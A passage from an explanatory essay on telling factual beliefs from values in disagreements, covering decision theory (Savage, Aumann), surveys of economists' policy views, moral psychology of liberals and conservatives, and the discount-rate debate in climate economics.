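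A hedged estimate may also have too wide a range to help a council that has to vote this year, and narrowing the range makes it more likely to be wrong. How to balance usefulness against the risk of error again depends on what is at stake. Betz's defence is therefore strongest where scientists have time, can list the main uncertainties, and can give a range narrow enough to be useful. Otherwise, it seems better to follow Rudner, who wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make.

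Douglas thinks that values help scientists decide how much evidence is enough and which errors to guard against, but that they can't replace evidence. Hoping that dioxin is harmless, for example, gives no one a reason to believe it. She writes that "Hume's prohibition remains in effect", so people still can't derive what ought to be the case from what is. Two scientists who classify the same slide differently may therefore disagree about how probable it is that the slide shows a tumour, or they may agree on the probability but have different priorities. Asking each of them for that probability will often show which is the case.

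### Can choices reveal beliefs and values separately?

Some scientists try to infer people's beliefs and values from their choices rather than from what they say. Suppose Nora is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if it stays dry. She may think rain has a probability of 1/2 and find money equally useful in either weather, or she may think the probability is only 1/3 and find money twice as useful on wet days, perhaps because she would need taxis.

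| Nora's view | Probability of rain | Value of $100 if it rains | Value of $100 if it is dry | Expected value of the rain ticket | Expected value of the dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money is equally useful in any weather | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Money is twice as useful on wet days | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Offering her more bets won't help. Her choices depend on the probability of each kind of weather multiplied by how useful money is in it. On either view, this product is the same for rain as for dry weather, so she would rank every pair of tickets the same way. Karni (2008) gives the general method in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. One can multiply each probability by any positive number, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each case by the number used for that case. The choices stay the same, so infinitely many sets of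 beliefs and values fit them.

Watching Nora learn doesn't help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is three times as probable before a wet day as before a dry one. If her probability of rain was 1/2, it rises to 3/4, and if it was 1/3, it rises to 3/5. Either way, the rain ticket is now worth three times as much to her as the dry one, because 3/4 is three times 1/4, and 3/5 × 2 is three times 2/5 × 1.

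#### Savage's assumption and Aumann's objection

The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have solved this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, those preferences fit a utility function together with exactly one set of probabilities. One condition is that someone who prefers one prize to another prefers it whatever happens, except in events they treat as impossible. Another is that someone who would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for one prize would do the same for any other prize worth winning.

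Nora can meet these conditions under either view in the table. Savage's method gives her a probability of 1/2 only because it also assumes that a given prize is worth the same to her whatever the weather. Economists call this state-independent utility, where a "state" is one of the ways the world could turn out. Karni calls the assumption a convention because no choice Nora could make among Savage's bets would show it to be false.

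Robert Aumann, who proved the theorem about people with common priors, challenged the assumption in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. His example was a Mr. Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) further supposes that Smith is a surgeon and that his wife wants his expert opinion before deciding whether to go ahead. She asks a decision theorist to infer that opinion from the bets he is willing to make.

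Suppose Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, but knows that he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. He would then be indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. A decision theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way would conclude that he puts her chance of surviving at 2/3. If her death would devastate him so much that money would mean nothing to him, he wouldn't pay anything for a ticket that pays out only if she dies, and the decision theorist would conclude that he is certain she will live.

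Other reactions would at least be detectable. Baccelli also supposes that Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, and would then value any sum at its square root instead of its face value. He can bet on her death, which has a probability of 1/2, or on her survival together with a one-in-five draw, which has a probability of 1/10. For a prize of $100, he would bet on survival and the draw, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of $9, he would bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This breaks Savage's condition that changing the prize should not change which event he bets on, so the decision theorist would know not to trust his choices.

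Savage replied that the difficulty was serious but that he was prepared to live with it. He suggested describing each consequence so fully that it would have the same value in all circumstances, even if this meant considering oddities such as being hanged without damage to one's health. This keeps the theory consistent but makes it harder to apply, because nobody can offer Smith a bet whose prize is his wife's company after her death.

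#### Asking as well as watching

Dreze and Rustichini conclude in a survey that when people can't influence the events they bet on, their choices don't reveal the probabilities they assign to those events, and that researchers may also have to consider hypothetical preferences. A researcher could ask Nora, "Would you rather have $100 on a day that was certain to be wet, or on a day that was certain to be dry?" If she strongly prefers the wet day, money is worth more to her in the rain, and the researcher can correct for that. Nobody can offer her a choice of weather, so the researcher has to rely on what she says she would prefer. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way.

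This matters most to economists who hoped to avoid relying on what people say. Anyone else can ask Mr. Smith what he thinks of the operation. He may answer dishonestly or struggle to separate what he expects from what he hopes, but his wife would still learn more from his answer than from his bets alone.

### Inferring the values of someone who makes mistakes

Nora and Mr. Smith both reason perfectly, and it is even harder to infer the values of people who don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn what people want from their behavior. They assumed it knew exactly what a person would do in every situation.

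Suppose a man buys a doughnut every morning. At least four explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Doughnuts | He always does what he wants most |
| Good health | He gives in to temptation |
| Nothing | He acts out of habit, whatever the result |
| To avoid doughnuts | He always does what he wants least |

With the details filled in, all four explanations predict the same behaviour in the bakery and everywhere else, though most people would take only the first two seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some way of choosing would produce that behaviour from those wants. The proof is short because one way of choosing is to ignore the wants and produce the behaviour regardless.

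Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to predict everything the man does. Saying that he wants to do exactly what he does, or that he wants nothing and acts out of habit, adds almost nothing to that. The explanation that he wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation is probably longer, because it has to include when he gives in, how easily, and to what. Reversing both his wants and his way of choosing adds only a step to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill and is bad at getting what he wants.

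The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that the researchers consider reasonable. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. But their basic point, that many sets of wants fit the same behaviour, doesn't depend on the choice of language or on which explanation is longer.

In practice people constantly judge each other's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions" that did not come from observing behaviour alone. Most people, for instance, would take the man's regret after eating the doughnut as a sign that he wanted to be healthy. Asking him wouldn't avoid the need for such assumptions, because his answers are behaviour too, and someone who always did what he wanted least might lie about it. But it is reasonable to assume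 that people usually mean what they say about themselves, and people who argue with each other usually have to assume this.

### A distinction with no sharp border

A more radical possibility is that people don't have separate beliefs and values to begin with. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes the writer presenting an idea for a tool to a colleague, who asks whether there are better ways to do it. The criticism is hard to accept because the writer's view of whether the tool will work is mixed up with fondness for the idea. The essay suggests that people have to work to separate their beliefs from their values, one question at a time. It contains no data, but it fits the common experience of not knowing whether you expect a plan to succeed or only want it to.

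Putnam objected to the idea that every meaningful statement must be either a description or an evaluation, not to the distinction itself. People can tell that a statement about an electron's charge is descriptive and that "torturing children is bad" is evaluative, yet have no useful way to classify "the king was cruel". If they disagree about whether he was cruel, they can ask what he did and whom he hurt, and see how much they still disagree.

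*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on LessWrong, asks why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values when the mathematics allows many other divisions. One suggestion in the comments is that the usual division makes it easier to share information. If people keep their differences in taste out of their probabilities, they can adopt a trusted expert's conclusions without reviewing the evidence themselves.

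If Mrs. Smith's husband tells her that her operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, she can weigh that against how much she wants to be cured and how long she would live without the operation. If she knows only that he would rather win $50 if she survives than $100 if she dies, she can't tell how much of his choice comes from medical knowledge and how much from his fear of losing her.

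## How much real disagreement is about facts, and how much about values?

It is often hard to tell how much of a disagreement comes from what people expect and how much from what they care about. In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman guessed that when disinterested citizens in Western countries, especially the United States, disagreed about economic policy, it was mostly because they expected different results. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove such differences, whereas people with different basic values could in the end only fight. For example, he argued that supporters and opponents of the minimum wage both wanted workers to earn enough to live on, but supporters expected it to reduce poverty and opponents expected it to put poor people out of work.

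A disagreement that is "mostly" about facts is hard to define here. In the town with the flood barrier, resident D voted to build and resident A voted against. D put the chance of a flood at 4% and A put it at 2%, and D also gave the damage twice as much weight. If D accepted A's 2%, D's weighted expected loss would fall to 8 million, less than the cost of the barrier, and D would vote no. D would also vote no after keeping the 4% but giving the damage the same weight as A. Either change alone would switch D's vote, but A would have to adopt both of D's views to vote yes. So we can't assign a percentage of this disagreement to facts.

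Researchers have mostly measured something easier, which is how well people's factual beliefs and their values predict the positions they take.

### What economists disagree about

If better economics can settle policy disputes, economists should be among the first to notice. In the summer of 1996, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities for *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). Replies came from 65 labour economists, who study jobs and wages (a 39% response rate), and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending (66%).

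The economists rated policy proposals from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor" and gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. They also answered four questions about values, including whether they favoured more redistribution of income and whether efficiency mattered more to them than equity. The surveys asked 13 policy questions, two of which appeared in both. At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one policy, a 25-cent rise in the tax on a gallon of gasoline.

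Economists' values predicted their policy positions better than their economic estimates did. The typical correlation between a value and a policy position was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical correlation between an estimate and a position was 0.18 for labour economists and 0.13 for public economists, and it was hardly higher when Fuchs and colleagues counted only the estimates that economic theory connects to the policy.

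They then combined the four answers about values into one left–right score and calculated how much of the variation in economists' positions this score and the relevant estimates could explain. The table gives six of the results.

| Proposal | Economists | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | labour | 3% | 51% | 51% |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families | labour | 4% | 47% | 51% |
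| End affirmative action | labour | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | public | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| Pay for schools from state rather than local taxes | public | 24% | 11% | 27% |
| Require people to save for retirement in their own accounts | public | 9% | 2% | 10% |

When both were included in the analysis, the values score was a statistically significant predictor on 10 of the 13 questions, and the estimates were on 4. For example, the more economists thought state funding would raise test scores, the more they favoured it. But the results did not support Friedman's own example, the minimum wage. Economists who expected an increase to destroy more teenage jobs were not reliably more opposed to it, even before the researchers took values into account.

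This was not because the economists agreed about the effect on jobs. At least a quarter thought that raising the minimum wage by 10% would cut teenage employment by 3% or more, and at least a quarter thought it would cause no drop.

A defender of Friedman could say that the survey asked about the wrong fact. Friedman thought the dispute depended on whether a minimum wage reduces poverty, and an economist can expect it to put some teenagers out of work and still reduce poverty. Fuchs and colleagues accepted that they might have left out estimates that mattered. Even together, estimates and values accounted on average for 38% of the variation among labour economists and 27% among public economists.

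Some of the questions were also ambiguous. The researchers thought the share of the country's wealth owned by the richest 1% of households was a plain matter of fact, until they learned that economists might or might not count pensions. This kind of ambiguity makes people's estimates look less connected to their positions than they are. It probably affected the values score less, because that score averaged four answers.

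A factual belief can also influence everyone's policy views and still have no average effect on them. Suppose economists learn that unions raise wages by more than they had thought. An economist who wants workers to have a larger share of income now has a stronger reason to favour unions, and one who worries that unions distort the economy has a stronger reason to oppose them. If there are equal numbers of each, their reactions cancel out. For this reason, Fuchs and colleagues expected economists' estimates of the wage effect to have no clear effect on their support for unions. They made the same point about estimates of how strongly drivers respond to gasoline prices, since a strong response makes a gasoline tax a worse way to raise money and a better way to reduce driving.

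### Hanson, Caplan and the direction of causes

The economist Robin Hanson drew a much stronger conclusion from these surveys. In *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that "most policy opinions are apparently determined almost entirely by values." Hanson begins a health economics course every year by telling students that learning the data will not change their opinions on health policy, partly because of an earlier survey of 50 leading health economists, also by Victor Fuchs. The survey scored disagreement from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). The economists scored 0.52 on factual questions about health and spending and 0.77 on policy questions, and their differences over the facts did not seem to explain their differences over policy.

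The evidence does not fully support that claim. Hanson used the draft of the labour and public economics surveys, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), and counted three proposals on which the estimates predicted positions.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib (2007) after the two had discussed it over lunch. Caplan wrote that many studies do find the expected link between people's factual beliefs and the policies they favour. He added that Hanson had admitted his real point was subtler, namely that once researchers know a person's values, knowing their factual beliefs does not help predict their positions any better. But Caplan suggested that learning facts might change the values. In his experience, for example, studying health economics can undermine the judgement "You shouldn't put a price on human life". Hanson thought this a slim hope but wanted to check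 it against data on how opinions change.

Caplan's example may not show a change in terminal values. A student who learns that a hospital with a fixed budget saves fewer lives if it ignores costs might give up the slogan because she still cares as much as before about saving lives. The objection still works, because a survey would record the slogan as a value.

Suppose 100 economists answer a survey about whether to raise welfare payments, and everyone who puts equity first is in favour and everyone who puts efficiency first is against.

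| | Puts equity first (all in favour) | Puts efficiency first (all against) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes redistribution wastes little money | 40 | 10 |
| Believes redistribution wastes a lot | 10 | 40 |

An economist's answer about equity perfectly predicts the economist's position, and adding the belief about waste doesn't improve the prediction. But three different histories could have produced this same table. The economists might have started with the evidence on waste, and most of those who found that redistribution wastes little might then have decided that equity deserved priority. The factual belief would then have produced most of the positions, and better evidence about waste would change many of them. Or they might have cared about equity or efficiency since they were students and accepted whichever estimates suited them, in which case better evidence might change very little. Or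 they might have picked up both their values and their estimates from the same teachers.

Fuchs and colleagues saw this problem. They noted that someone who believes redistribution is very wasteful might place a low value on equity for that reason. They doubted that their economists were doing this but found it hard to devise a test. Their own survey suggests that some of the economists' apparent lack of interest in redistribution came from a belief that it reduces efficiency. The survey asked whether they favoured more redistribution, and also whether they would favour it if it did not reduce efficiency. On a 100-point scale, support was about 12 points higher on the second question among labour economists and 16 points higher among public economists.

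Half the labour economists in the 1996 survey, chosen at random, gave their estimates before their policy opinions, and the other half gave them after. Those who gave their estimates first were less likely to support higher welfare payments, even after the researchers allowed for their views on redistribution, but the order made no significant difference to the other five proposals. This is slight evidence that thinking about the facts can change a person's position, even without new facts. Other experiments have found that people's values also influence their factual beliefs.

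### Agreement about effects

Economists often agree about what policies would do. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the responses of a panel of 41 prominent economists to 80 statements between September 2011 and October 2012. The Chicago Booth School of Business chose the panel from seven top departments and included people of different political persuasions. Only 6% of the answers went against the consensus. Panel members were about 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain, and 8 points less likely to reject the consensus, on topics with a large academic literature than on topics with none.

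The 6% figure depends on a generous definition of consensus. An answer counted against the consensus only if an economist agreed with a statement that the panel on balance rejected, or the reverse. On one question, 41% were uncertain whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point, and everyone else who gave an opinion disagreed that they would. This counted as complete consensus. If every departure from the most common answer counts, the figure is 30%.

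Gordon and Dahl also looked for liberal and conservative camps on the panel. They took statements on which views about fairness or market failures might matter and identified the answer a free-market economist would give. If there were camps, some panel members would consistently have given that answer and others the opposite one, but the answers were what one would expect if there were no camps. The sociologists Tod Van Gunten, John Levi Martin and Misha Teplitskiy disputed this in 2016 after reanalysing the panel's answers. They found an underlying ideological dimension related to the economists' departments and party sympathies.

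Differences in the questions help explain why the panel largely agreed while Fuchs and colleagues found disagreement. Many of the panel's statements were predictions. One, about whether cheap natural gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports, split the panel almost evenly because there was so little research. Fuchs and colleagues asked what the government should do. An earlier survey of 464 economists found the same contrast. The economists largely agreed on most of the questions, which were mainly factual, but their disagreement score was 0.83 on the seven that asked what "should" happen.

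People also agree more easily on a statement than on a number. An economist who thinks a higher minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 1% and one who thinks it would cut it by 3% can agree that employment would fall. In the 1996 survey, economists' estimates still differed despite a large literature. Labour economists agreed most closely on how much unions raise wages, with the middle half of answers between 10% and 15%. Fuchs and colleagues credited this agreement to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who had spent many years working out why studies of the question disagreed.

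Specialists who have read the same research should have fewer factual disagreements than the citizens Friedman had in mind, so values may explain more of what is left. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva asked large samples of Americans what income and estate taxes do and whether they are fair. Support for higher taxes on the rich was much more closely tied to people's views on fairness, the benefits of redistribution and the government than to their worries about economic efficiency. Stantcheva also showed short videos to people chosen at random. Videos explaining who gains and who loses from progressive taxes raised support for them, while videos explaining only the economic costs had little effect.

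People disagree about taxes partly because of values and partly because of facts, such as who gains from a tax and whether the government would waste the money. The videos about gains and losses probably worked by giving people information relevant to values they already had.

### Moral judgements that depend on facts

Economic policies are a favourable case for Friedman, since almost everyone judges them partly by their results. Many moral disagreements also depend on facts, though we might expect them to depend more on values. The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Cecilia Wainryb argued that people can judge an action differently because they make different factual assumptions about it. For example, two parents who both care about a child's welfare may disagree about whether a father may spank his son, because one believes spanking teaches children to behave and the other believes it only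 hurts them.

In the 1940s, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, looking for a moral disagreement that factual assumptions could not explain. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt looked for a Hopi belief that would explain why their view differed from that of white Americans, such as that birds feel no pain or that the gods reward animals who suffer, but he found none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *Hopi Ethics* (1954) concluded that the two peoples differed in some basic moral attitudes.

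The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams later criticised this conclusion. To show that a disagreement persists even when both sides agree on the facts, an investigator has to know all the relevant facts as each side sees them, which is hard for an outsider. Some of the Hopi remarked that Brandt was asking them "hard questions", and people who have never had to put a belief into words may not mention it. But it also seems unreasonable to assume that some undiscovered belief must explain the disagreement, because then no evidence could ever show that two peoples have different values.

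The Stanford Encyclopedia describes confident estimates of how much moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions as premature. One reason is that philosophers disagree about what counts as a distorting influence. For instance, many think emotion distorts moral judgement, while others think people sometimes need it to see what matters.

### Left and right

According to Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, American liberals judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. If the theory is right, many political arguments between them are about values.

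The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues think instead that both sides base their moral judgements on harm and disagree about who is likely to suffer it. Dolan (2026) describes their studies, led by Jake Womick and Emily Kubin, in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. In one, 932 people rated how vulnerable various targets were to harm and mistreatment. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to the environment and to marginalised groups such as immigrants, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the divine and to powerful people such as police officers. People at both political extremes ranked the groups in the same order, with immigrants above chief executives, but the far left saw a much larger gap.

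In a study of 484 people and eight political issues, adding these ratings to measures of people's moral foundations improved predictions of their positions. The ratings predicted positions much better than moral foundations did on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups. They also predicted which charities 186 people chose when the researchers promised to donate real money.

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, concluded that liberals' and conservatives' underlying values "aren't that different to begin with" (University at Buffalo School of Management, *Liberals and conservatives see different victims*, 2026). On this view, the way to reduce political conflict is to address people's perceptions of who is vulnerable.

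That conclusion treats the ratings as factual beliefs, and some of them are, since injury records bear on how often police officers get hurt. But one study also asked about the vulnerability of the American flag. People who want to ban flag burning and people who want to allow it agree about what fire does to cloth, so disagreement about physical facts can hardly explain why they rate the flag differently. Someone might give it a high rating because burning it seems so wrong. "Mistreatment" is a thick concept, and people who rate how likely a group is to suffer it have to decide which treatment is bad. The ratings probably mix beliefs about risk with judgements about what people deserve.

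In one experiment, 506 people read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about ways the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly than people who only read the story, while those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. Thinking about someone's vulnerability can therefore change a moral judgement, but the experiment doesn't show that the participants learned a fact, because writing about a person's troubles might also have made them more sympathetic.

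Other research finds that the values themselves differ, but less than people think. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* compared people's own answers to a questionnaire on the moral foundations with the answers they thought a typical liberal or conservative would give. Participants correctly predicted that liberals would care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity, but they exaggerated the differences.

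The questionnaire may also exaggerate moral differences between left and right. Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Competing moral minds?*, used two other methods in six tests with American adults and found smaller differences. One possible problem is that the questionnaire's items on loyalty and authority don't specify which group or authority they mean. A liberal might care about respect for authority in general but think of conservative authorities when answering.

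*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* examined this by specifying the politics of the group concerned. Conservatives still cared more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity when the group was politically moderate, which suggests a real difference in values. But in one of its two studies, conservatives expressed more concern about harm than liberals did when the potential victims were conservatives. That part of the difference is about whose side people are on, which is still a disagreement in attitude, but not about whether harm matters.

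Moral dilemmas are another way to look for differences in values, because the researcher can specify the consequences in advance. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes three studies, with American and British participants, in which liberals' judgements depended more than conservatives' on the consequences of an action. The two groups did not differ in how much they responded to moral norms, such as a rule against killing. Different factual beliefs cannot easily explain the difference over consequences if the participants accepted the facts in the story, though the students who read about Julie and Mark did not entirely accept the facts they were given.

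Small differences in values can still put people on opposite sides of a vote. Residents C and D of the town with the flood barrier disagreed only when the chance of a flood was between 2.5% and 5%. If D had given the losses of households that cannot rebuild a weight of 1.1 instead of 2, that range would have shrunk to between about 4.5% and 5%, but they would still have voted against each other at 4.8%. Political campaigns tend to concentrate on similarly close decisions, because nobody needs to campaign over choices both sides would make the same way.

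## What do people disagree about when they disagree on climate policy?

Someone who votes against a carbon tax may doubt that people are warming the planet. Or they may be sure of it but expect the tax to achieve nothing, care little about anyone born in 2120, or think richer countries should go first. Evidence bears on only some of these reasons, and you can't tell from the vote which reason a person has. An argument about climate policy can involve at least seven questions.

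| Question | Kind | What could change someone's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are people causing the warming? | factual | temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases |
| How much warming will follow? | factual | past climates, climate models, and how much people go on to emit |
| How much damage will it do? | factual, but mixed once someone adds it up in money | harvests, deaths and floods in past hot years |
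| What would a policy cost and achieve? | factual | the results of similar policies |
| How much do future people count? | value | arguments about fairness between generations |
| Whose losses count? | value | arguments about duties to foreigners, the poor and other species |
| Who should pay? | mixed | emissions records, and views on responsibility |

Giving full weight to people in 2120 is a reason to support the tax only for someone who also expects warming to hurt them and the tax to reduce that warming.

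### Warming, damage and cost

Evidence has largely settled the cause of recent global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded in 2021 that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet. It estimated that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming between the second half of the nineteenth century and the 2010s, close to the recorded 1.06°C.

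The size of future warming is less certain. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C in the long run. By 2021 it had narrowed this range to 2.5°C to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. How much people will emit is also uncertain. The United Nations Environment Programme projected in late 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Someone who warns of 2.8°C doesn't contradict someone who expects less warming because governments will do more.

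Damage is harder to forecast. Researchers can measure what heat does to crops and count the deaths in a heatwave, but a forecast for 2100 also needs assumptions about how people will live by then. The University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half once researchers allow for expected economic growth, according to McDermott's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions* (2025). The estimates also leave out some effects. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an economist who worked on the American government's figures writes that scientists can model rising seas and scarce fresh water but have no credible way to predict the migration or conflict that might follow.

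The estimates are still more than guesswork. When the US Department of Energy published a sceptical climate report in July 2025, Harvard's Salata Institute (2025) objected that the report had ignored the past decade of peer-reviewed research on damages. Economists know much more about climate damages than they did ten years ago, but they still can't measure some that may be large.

Estimates of what a policy costs can differ widely even within one government. In February 2026 President Trump said that repealing vehicle emissions standards, along with the scientific finding behind them, would save Americans $1.3 trillion. The administration's own analyses put the costs of the repeal between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026). One dispute is over how much drivers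 gain from using less fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted only the first 2.5 years of fuel savings, on the grounds that drivers dislike the technology that produces them. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* attributes this choice to a misreading of the research. How much drivers would pay to save fuel is a factual question, even though it is about their preferences.

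### How much does a harm in 100 years count?

Much of the harm from carbon dioxide emitted today will fall on people not yet born, while people alive now would pay to prevent it. Economists compare the two using a social discount rate, which sets how much less a cost or benefit counts in public decisions for each year it lies in the future. At 1.4% a year, a trillion dollars of damage in 100 years is worth 1 trillion ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰ today, or about $249 billion. At 4.5%, it is worth about $12 billion. A government using the lower rate could justify spending about 20 times as much to prevent the same damage.

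*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) describes a famous dispute over the discount rate between the British economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for his government, and the American economist William Nordhaus. Stern arrived at a rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus at a long-term rate of 4.5%, and they reached radically different views on how far to cut emissions.

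#### The Ramsey rule

Economists often break the rate into parts with a rule that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- δ (delta) is pure time preference, how much less a person's well-being counts for each year later that they live. It is a value.
- η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it matters a quarter as much. This is mainly a value.
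- g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes. It is a forecast, and so a factual belief.

Stern set pure time preference (δ) at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth (g) at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. At that growth rate people will be about 3.64 times as rich in 100 years, so with η at 1 a dollar of damage to them counts as about 27 cents. Pure time preference lowers that to 25 cents, so a trillion dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about $249 billion today. Nearly all of Stern's discount therefore comes from expecting future people to be richer, rather than from caring less about them.

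Stern's δ of 0.1% a year reflects the chance that a catastrophe would leave nobody alive to benefit, not a preference for people alive today. At that rate, the chance of extinction over a century is roughly 10%. Someone who shared his values but thought extinction less likely would choose a smaller δ, so the δ in a published calculation may depend partly on a factual belief.

Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η, which with growth of 1.5% gives a discount rate of 4.5%. If he had accepted Stern's growth forecast, his rate would have fallen only to 4.1%, and he would have valued the trillion at about 18 billion instead of 12 billion. Stern's valuation would still have been almost 14 times as high, so their disagreement was mostly not about growth.

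The forecast matters more for someone who doubts that growth will continue. If people in 2120 were poorer than people today, ηg, the growth term in the discount rate, would be negative, and a loss to them could count for more than the same loss to us. Climate change might slow growth, so a belief about climate damage can affect the discount rate as well as the estimate of future losses being discounted.

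#### Reading the rate from markets

Nordhaus chose his δ and η so that the resulting discount rate would match what people earn on their investments. Economists who take this approach treat the discount rate as something to observe. Their best argument doesn't depend on any view about how much future people count. If investments earn 4.5% a year, 12 billion invested today will grow to about a trillion in 100 years. The people of 2120 would then be better off if we invested 50 billion for them than if we spent it to prevent a trillion in damage.

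That argument depends on someone actually investing the money and leaving it to the people warming would harm. It also assumes that money can make up for what they would lose, which is more plausible for a flooded warehouse than for a drowned island. Even the market rate is uncertain. Drupp and colleagues cite figures showing that government bonds worldwide earned an average of 1.8% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016. Company shares earn more, but part of their return is compensation for risk. At 1.8%, the trillion is worth about 168 billion, much nearer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's.

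Economists who choose the discount rate on ethical grounds object that interest rates come from the choices of people alive today, mostly about their own lives, and that unborn people do not lend or borrow. It is a fact that bonds earned 1.8%, but a government that discounts future people's losses at 1.8% also needs the premise that it ought to treat them as savers treat themselves. Hume wanted writers to explain this step from "is" to "ought". Researchers can also estimate η from people's choices, and one such study argued for a value between 1.5 and 2 in the United Kingdom, but a government that uses the estimate needs the same kind of premise.

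But market returns matter to the ethical approach too. Someone who cares as much about people in 2120 as about people today still has to ask which use of the money would help them most, and that depends partly on what other investments would earn.

#### What the experts accept

Drupp and colleagues searched leading economics journals for work on discounting and surveyed over 200 of the experts they found. They asked each expert to recommend a long-term discount rate and, separately, to give its components. Of the 627 people they approached, 185 gave numbers.

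| Quantity | Median | Mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| How fast extra money loses importance (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |

The experts disagreed widely about the rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% gave 0.1% or less. At the median of 0.5%, the well-being of someone living 100 years from now counts about 61% as much as that of someone alive today. At the mean of 1.1% it counts about a third as much, and at 8% less than a thousandth. Ramsey thought the well-being of future people should count equally. A common reply is that in a growing economy with no end in sight, this could require people today to save most of what they earn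 for richer descendants.

Despite this, more than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. The survey asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they could recommend, and many of the ranges overlapped. Two experts can also arrive at 2% from different assumptions. One may set δ at zero and η at 1 and expect growth of 2%, while another sets δ at 1% and η at 1 and expects growth of 1%. They could give a government the same advice while disagreeing about both how fast the economy will grow and what people owe future generations.

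People who agree on a range of 1% to 3% can still disagree substantially, since the trillion is worth about 370 billion at 1% and 52 billion at 3%. The experts also disagreed over method. Four-fifths thought both ethics and forecast returns should influence the rate, and on average they gave ethics 62% of the weight. Someone who relied only on forecast returns would typically recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than someone who relied only on ethics.

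Few experts simply applied the Ramsey rule. Drupp and colleagues calculated the discount rate that the rule gives from each expert's own inputs. These rates averaged 3.5%, well above the experts' average recommendation of 2.3%. Many experts wanted to allow for things the simple rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth or the growing scarcity of natural goods.

### Whose losses count?

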